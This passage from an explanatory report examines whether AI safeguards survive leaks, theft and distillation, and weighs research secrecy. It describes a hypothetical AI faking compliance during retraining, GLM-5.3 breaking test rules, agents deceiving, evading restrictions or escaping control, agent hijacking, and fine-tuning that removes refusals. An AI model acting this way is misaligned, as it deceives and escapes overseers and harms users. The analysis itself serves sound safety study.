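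Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to one common fine-tuning technique, which trains a small add-on to the network instead of adjusting all of its weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 traits and found that the strength of transfer varied widely between them, although related traits tended to transfer together. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for finding and blocking a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. Its experiments used only one model, with 7 billion weights. Its theory assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, so the method might miss a trait that appears only in certain contexts, like the misbehaviour after fish recipes.

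A fondness for cats is too different from a developer's safety training for these results to show much about whether caution survives distillation. Ordinary imitation probably matters more. A student model learns to refuse if its training data contains refusals, and a copier who wants the teacher's programming skill has no reason to collect them. Government claims that copied models lack the originals' safeguards are consistent with this reasoning. The copier could add separate safety training, but the teacher's answers won't teach the student caution unless somebody chooses the questions for that purpose.

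### Building models that resist alteration

A developer might try to build a model that resists retraining. Much of the research on this tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model so that further training can't restore it. The results have been poor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best such methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each of which is a small update to the weights.

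In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon by removing documents about it from the pre-training data. A simple filter flagged documents with two or more suspicious terms, and in some versions a small language model then checked the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered data and some on all of it.

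The filtered models knew much less about the forbidden subject and performed as well as the unfiltered models on other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. A model that never had the knowledge must learn it, which takes longer than recovering knowledge it had only learned to hide.

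Three hundred million tokens is still less than a thousandth of the 550 billion on which the models originally trained, and a well-funded group could afford far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. The models were small by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions as a harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge.

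Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that people would alter them and tried to find out how bad the result could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. When they altered the larger of the two models, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability.

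Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was generally weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level, though it did about as well as o3 in an outside organisation's biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even this altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what people could already download. However, they had not retrained those models, so they acknowledge underestimating them.

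OpenAI's test was careful, though the company was assessing its own product. Altering the model completely defeated its safeguards, and the release looked acceptable because the altered model was not yet dangerous enough to matter. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets in the model's pre-training, with no clear effect on its biology scores. Comparing this with the results in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering has to be very thorough to work.

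*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so their weakness may not limit the danger for long. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that current safeguards typically fail when someone modifies the model, and calls resistance to tampering a central unsolved problem. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), most developers of leading open-weight models don't report any tests of how their models behave after tampering.

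All of this work protects knowledge or refusals. It is much harder to see how filtering could protect a goal. A developer can leave information about a virus out of the training data, but a model that understands people will have read about selfishness, cruelty and obedience to bad masters. Vetter and colleagues' work with villain stories suggests filtering out such stories as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a discouraging study that compared four versions of the pre-training data. Narrow fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment after all four, including the version that had initially left the model best aligned.

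### Systems that would resist

For current language models, the third claim in the worry about leaks largely holds. A recipient with the weights can remove restraints and shift a model's general character. Giving the model one chosen bad purpose and nothing else is harder, but skill helps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied an unusually easy case, in which they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was simple to detect, and the fine-tuning was brief.

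A friendly AI of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2001 would try to prevent harmful changes to its goals. The models in these experiments were not designed to do that. When a safeguard lasted for 10,000 steps, it was because the missing knowledge took a long time to teach, not because the model resisted. Such a result therefore gives no estimate of how long a system that did resist would hold out.

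Such a system's options would depend on the kind of training. When a thief fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of examples, the examples determine the updates, and the model has no obvious way to influence them. In reinforcement learning, the thief rewards answers that the model itself produces, so a system that understood what was happening could behave as the thief wanted during training and return to its old goals afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues' models show that a network can pass a standard test while keeping an earlier disposition for particular situations. Nothing suggests that those models were hiding anything on purpose, but a more capable system might be able to.

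The thief would still have a large advantage. The AI can't resist anything until somebody runs it, and the thief can keep a clean copy of the weights, discard every failed attempt and start again. To withstand this, a friendly AI would have to defeat or deceive the thief on every attempt, including the first ones, when it might not know it had been stolen.

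## Recorded leaks, thefts and copying campaigns

No recorded theft has involved an AI that resisted. The systems people have leaked, stolen or copied so far are ordinary language models, along with the code and know-how behind them. These cases can't show how a friendly AI would fare in the wrong hands, but they are the best evidence on how designs get out, what recipients build with them and how long that takes.

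### Weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned that version into Alpaca, a model that followed instructions, for less than $600. They trained it on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models.

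Academics could get the weights with Meta's permission, so Alpaca didn't depend on the leak, but anyone with a leaked copy could follow the same method. LLaMA was a base model with little safety training to remove. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 about spam, fraud and malware, mostly as possible harms. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights for military intelligence, a use Meta's terms forbid. But Meta had been publishing the weights of newer Llama models since July 2023, so this no longer required a leak. The leak probably brought cheap fine-tuning forward by a few months.

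A smaller case followed in January 2024, when someone who worked for a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. In both cases the weights got out through someone who had permission to hold them. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, since a victim may not notice a theft.

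At the end of September 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt by China or other hostile parties to get at their model weights. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. Reuters reporter Alper noted in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights were known, while there were many reports of models being copied through their outputs.

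A week later, a theft that may have included weights came to light at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), a well-known criminal group stole billing records and "secrets", meaning the keys that give people and programs access to each other's systems. Fireworks discovered this on 6 October. Later that month, hackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and on 24 October they used that access to run their own programs on those machines.

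Fireworks at first found no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models. It later said that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Inc. Russia reports that the company also listed model weights among the data exposed in the second breach. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files.

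If these accounts are right, the hackers could access real model weights, though probably not very valuable ones. Fireworks specialises in running open-weight models, so a customer's unfinished model was most likely a partly fine-tuned version of something anyone can download. There is no sign that anyone has built a rival system from these files. The known harm came from other stolen data. Uber had to warn nearly 150,000 drivers that their personal details had been stolen, and Inc. Russia reports that an intruder used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension connected with the programming tool Cursor.

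The hackers may have been more interested in using models than in copying them. Fireworks connected the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators found cases where this caused more than $100,000 in charges in a day. The thief gets no copy, so the owner can cut off the access, and any safeguards on the service stay in place. Outsiders also gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that they used it continuously, though not for cyberattacks.

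### Code and trade secrets

Value The Markets also reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours. The files belonged to Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on top of the company's models, so they showed how the tool directs a model but not how Anthropic trains one. A similar leak from the kind of project Yudkowsky imagined in 2001 might have exposed the entire AI.

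Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. Toner has warned that a valuable secret may fit into one internal message, and outsiders can't tell whether the hacker found one.

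The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is better documented because it went to trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account. The documents described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. While still at Google, Ding was in talks to join one Chinese company and was founding another, and he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. There is no sign that his company built a working copy before prosecutors charged him in March 2024.

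American developers have accused each other too. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, claiming he took confidential files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring its staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the second suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not any misconduct by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to amend the suit.

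Nobody has publicly identified a finished model built from secrets taken in any of these cases. The secrets may have been of little use, or borrowed methods may be very hard to recognise in a finished model. A developer who hears that a rival's approach works may save months without copying any code.

### Outputs

Copying a model through its outputs leaves more evidence, because the copier has to query the model on the victim's own machines. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

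| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Account data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using a computer, interpreting images | Account data matched public profiles of senior staff |
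| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Account data and network infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but it may have used them efficiently. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which produces examples for training a model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which is the job of the scoring model in reinforcement learning. The copier writes those criteria, so it decides what its own model will learn to value.

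Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its questions to that model within 24 hours.

The US government made a broader accusation in April. In a White House memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, science adviser Michael Kratsios described coordinated campaigns that used jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

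On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Moonshot allegedly copied from 18 models to train its Kimi K2 and K3.

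Much of this evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it favors the export controls that it says its findings justify. But it could see the traffic itself, and it says other companies confirmed some of what it saw. The case that large-scale copying took place is strong. Whether the copying was illegal is less clear, and Anthropic's own complaint was that it violated the company's terms of service and regional restrictions.

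American developers have also faced questions about using rivals' outputs. In March 2023 *The Information* reported that Google had trained its chatbot Bard partly on ChatGPT conversations people had posted. Google denied this. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, and OpenAI replied that testing rival models was standard in the industry. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard practice begins. CyberScoop noted that the American companies themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their training data. The agencies acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses, but objected to the scale and aggressiveness of the Chinese campaigns.

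### How much the copying explains

People who agree that the copying happened disagree about how much it contributed to the Chinese developers' progress. Anthropic says that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The three agencies went further and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Toner's view that distillation cannot copy a whole model suggests a more limited contribution.

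The amounts involved support Toner on one point. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than a thousandth of that. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Anzen Research, a small group that audited it, and no collection of answers could replace the pre-training that a network that size needs. But a small amount of data can matter a great deal later in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or carry out long tasks. Alpaca needed only 52,000 examples to turn a base model into a passable assistant.

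DeepSeek became famous for the first versions of V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies date the copying campaigns from at least late 2024, so unless the copying began earlier, it had little time to shape those versions. CyberScoop lists Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek copied from, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and could only have helped with later updates. DeepSeek's researchers said in a 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that they had not deliberately trained it on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages in its base model's training data contained some.

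The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's training figure of $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the real cost of the data obtained by distillation. That objection is fair against anyone who treats the figure as the whole cost of the model, but DeepSeek said from the start that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

Independent tests give some idea of how far the accused developers still lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had copied billions of tokens from two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test of fixing software, against 81%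 for GPT-5.5 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Opus 4.8.

So if Z.ai used those outputs for GLM-5.2, they didn't make it as capable as the models that produced them. Some of the data may have gone into Z.ai's next model instead. Comparing the same model trained with and without the copied answers would show how much they contribute, but only the accused developers could do this.

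The American accusers point to chips as well as distillation. The Decoder reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of having access to advanced, export-controlled Nvidia chips. Anthropic argues that copying on this scale requires such chips. If that is right, distillation reduces the advantage of better research more than that of better hardware, much as the models of a hardware race would suggest.

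How quickly people have used leaked, stolen or copied AI work has varied with what they obtained. People were running and adapting LLaMA within days of its leak. Developers accused of continuously copying other models' outputs have still produced models that trail the leaders by several months. For stolen secrets, there is no finished product from which to measure the delay.

### Do copies lose their safeguards?

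Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse for weapons and hacking. Kratsios made a similar claim in April, but he seems to have meant different safeguards. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he was worried about losing the guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

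Early tests of DeepSeek fit Anthropic's claim. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that with publicly known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads while working for its user. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that even DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions.

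The results for GLM-5.2 were better. CAISI gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and it refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. It never refused the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software but had no openly malicious purpose.

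The agencies list both Z.ai and DeepSeek as copiers, but the two companies' models differ widely in how well they refuse harmful requests. This suggests that a copy's safeguards depend heavily on how much effort its developer puts into them. Z.ai delayed its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks for more safety testing.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters that the developers run alongside them to block dangerous subjects. Someone who trains on a model's answers can't copy those filters, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the companies offer their models, not just from the models themselves. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, so the tests show only the minimum that a determined user could get from such a model.

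Filters on the original may also limit what a copier can learn. When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks the testers set. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that it was much less capable than the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code. The leading models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated break-in with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading models reached 28.5.

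The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain this result. They block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it, and a model trained on them could do well in general without learning to attack software. The testers had switched off the filters on the American models, so they saw skills that ordinary customers, and therefore copiers, hardly ever could. This is plausible, though Kimi K3 might simply have been weaker at the hardest tasks.

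Any such protection didn't last long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it against Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic also found that people could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its ordinary abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers reached broadly similar conclusions. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks and completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once.

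A developer that trains a model partly on a closed model's answers and then publishes the new model's weights gives everyone a system they can retrain, even though the closed model's weights never left its company's computers. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and according to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone can remove that model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

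### Less safeguarded is not the same as non-friendly

A model that helps build a cyberattack when asked is dangerous, but it is doing what its user wants. An unfriendly AI has harmful or indifferent goals of its own. Refusal tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, but they give little evidence of what it would try to do without being asked. Anzen Research made a similar criticism of the official assessment of Kimi K3, which covered the model's capabilities but not its intentions.

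Some developers of copied models have given them different values from the originals. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and with 7% in English. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to give its own models values that Anthropic hadn't chosen. This would be a small-scale example of the goal replacement predicted in the older argument, done for the purpose of censorship.

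The Straits Times describes other behaviour that is closer to misalignment. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory in tests that told it not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules. In September 2026, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) running on Chinese models. But there was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had. On this evidence, the copies are no further from friendliness than the originals in at least one respect.

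In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. This may be the most serious recorded harm involving a model from one of the accused developers. The House Homeland Security Committee calls it an early warning, citing public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is an example of misuse, but it doesn't show that the model had harmful goals, or that the attack would have failed without abilities copied from American models. The agencies do say that DeepSeek copied skills useful for agents, which a tool of this kind would need.

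In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails failed to identify the company as a defender. It then switched to GLM-5.2 and quickly contained the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that because the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the attackers' data and the credentials it referred to never left them.

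## Keeping research secret

Rivals learn much of what they know about a developer's methods from papers its researchers publish, so the simplest way to contain a dangerous idea is not to publish it. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about when secrecy is wise, because it also keeps safety methods from other developers.

### Kinds of dangerous information

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. His examples are mostly about weapons, espionage and business, but several of his categories fit an AI design.

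| Hazard | Where the risk comes from | Example in an AI design |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus | Source code or model weights |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without the details | One sentence describing a better training method |
| Attention hazard | Pointing out that something already public is important | A warning that a particular known method is close to becoming dangerous |
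| Template hazard | An example that others can imitate | The way a successful laboratory organises its work |
| Competitiveness hazard | A rival's gain, even if the rival means no harm | A leak that shortens the leader's lead |
| Development hazard | Progress itself, whoever makes it | A theory that makes powerful AI easier for everyone to build |

Idea hazards are especially hard to contain. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as the first atomic bomb did, makes others more likely to succeed. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

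Bostrom also explains how research can be a mistake even when nobody publishes it. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemy, inventing new generations faster leaves its lead the same and brings both countries more destructive weapons sooner. He suggests that such a country might advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose methods always leak after a year.

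He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it instead of keeping the information secret, because the benefits far outweigh the harm. People can also put less effort into discovering certain things, or publish more when the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth.

### Secrecy by default

In 2018, the institute behind Friendly AI, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, stopped deciding case by case whether to publish its results. Its director announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety (Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*).

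The policy covered a programme, begun the year before, to find an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks. Soares wanted methods that were as widely useful as the usual ones but produced systems people could understand and direct. Some work from MIRI's older line of theoretical research remained public, and MIRI listed several recent examples in its fundraising appeal that year.

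Soares's main reason was that nobody could tell in advance which ideas about alignment would also make AI more capable. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on each result, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. It doesn't make programs faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to share as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and that it might take years to find out which.

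He also found that researchers were avoiding whole areas they hadn't yet checked, because they knew an idea might prove dangerous five or ten years later. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. The policy let them have an idea before worrying about whether to publish it.

Soares added that outsiders would lose little, because most of the work was too confused to help them. He compared it to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks on electricity, hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. This argument is in slight tension with his main reason, since notes that no friendly researcher can use should not help a careless one much either. He could answer that a reader with years to spare might condense them. He also accepted that if current methods were already close to AGI, there would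 be little time for the institute's ideas to make AI more capable, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. The institute would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, get criticism from outsiders and work with people studying the same problems elsewhere. Late publication would give others less time to build on a result, and they might waste effort rediscovering it. He still expected the policy to speed up the institute's research overall.

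In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017 and said its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. In January 2024, it said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and turned mainly to policy and public communication. The research fell short of what Soares had hoped for, but it might have done so even if MIRI had published it. Because most of it stayed private, outsiders can't judge whether secrecy slowed it down or kept anything dangerous from reaching others.

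### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried temporary secrecy in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) says OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public, so that the maker has time to fix it.

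Critics borrowed arguments from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University published a replication of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same and that holding back the weights was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it believed people need to study an attack to defend against it. At first the team gave the larger version's weights only to researchers who asked by email, but it released them to everyone several months later.

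Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous but said this called for more openness, because researchers needed access to the tools to guard against misuse.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 may have written too badly to be much use to a propagandist, so this doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile. The replication shows that once OpenAI had described the method, withholding the weights delayed others by only a few months.

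Developers have become much more secretive since 2017, when Bostrom wrote about openness. At that time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, partly because talented recruits wanted to build a reputation by publishing. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety.

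In 2026 the leading American companies still keep the weights and training methods of their best models private. They do publish safety information, including test results and, in Anthropic's case, the principles it wants Claude to follow. Companies now use staged release mostly to control who may use a model hosted on their own machines, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from general release. Chinese developers such as Z.ai publish the weights of models that are only months behind, so secrecy at a few companies protects only their lead.

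### When publishing helps the defence

Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides of the GPT-2 debate relied too heavily on the example of computer security, where disclosure works unusually well. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw even without disclosure.

Other kinds of knowledge help attackers much more. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks all over the world by hand. Similarly, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

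Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication by asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. In AI, a new insight mostly helps strong teams that had nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker teams, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

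They tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Attackers using AI often exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Automatic detection helps less than it might, because attackers can use a published detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team used its detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on many of them.

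The framework deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science. An appendix extends it to careless users, who are closer to the "Dr. Amoral" of the earlier debate. With careless users, a defender can fix the technology itself. This makes publishing a safety method more attractive, since a careless builder doesn't want a disaster and may accept a free fix. But if the disaster is an unfriendly AI too powerful to stop, the fix is useless unless the builder adopts it before switching the system on.

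### Opening one part at a time

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that safety researchers disagreed. Bostrom's 2017 paper gives the most detailed answer. In the near term, he expected almost any increase in openness to do good, because it spreads useful techniques at little cost, except for things like the code of autonomous weapons. His long-term view depends on what the developer opens.

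| What the developer opens | Possible long-term benefit | Possible long-term harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | One small group is less likely to keep all the benefits of AI | A closer race, in which the leader can't pause or accept a slower, safer system |
| Safety methods | Everyone can use and improve them | Little, unless they reveal how to build the rest |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
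| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the project | Little |

Bostrom illustrates the harm from a closer race with an AI that is finished except for six more months of safety work. A developer with a year's lead has time to do that work. If many rivals have the same code, at least one of them will probably skip the work and run the AI.

He also gives a simple model of how shared ideas help small teams. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and a researcher finds any particular one at a rate of *r* per year. Someone who works alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability

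*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*),

and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people, *nr* replaces *r*.

If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea, and a team of ten has a 63% chance. When an AI needs five ideas, the team has about a 1 in 10 chance of finding them all, and the lone researcher has about a 1 in 128,000 chance. But if four of the five are public, the lone researcher's chance rises to almost 10%, while the team's rises only to 63%. Leaking the four ideas would have the same effect as publishing them. Bostrom says the model is too simple to be realistic. It also ignores hardware, so it applies only to a race in which software is the bottleneck.

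If dangerous AI is still far off, today's ideas will have spread anyway by the time the race gets close, so a project could publish now and stop publishing later. But if everyone knows that it may stop, its openness is no longer a believable promise to share the benefits.

The answer also depends on how much weight future generations get. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so someone who prioritizes people alive today might accept more risk to get a life-saving technology sooner. Someone who weighs future generations equally would care more about avoiding extinction, and therefore about making the race less competitive.

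### Objections to secrecy

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, which was also Hibbard's main argument for open-source AI. Bostrom adds that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they soon notice when a system doesn't work. Outsiders might correct this, and they have less commercial reason to work on capability. An exceptionally careful group could lose by letting less careful people in, but Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally careful. He proposes letting outsiders work on a project's safety and supervise its plans without seeing all of its technical details. This answers much of the objection to secrecy, although some errors, such as a false proof of Friendliness, may be visible only in the details.

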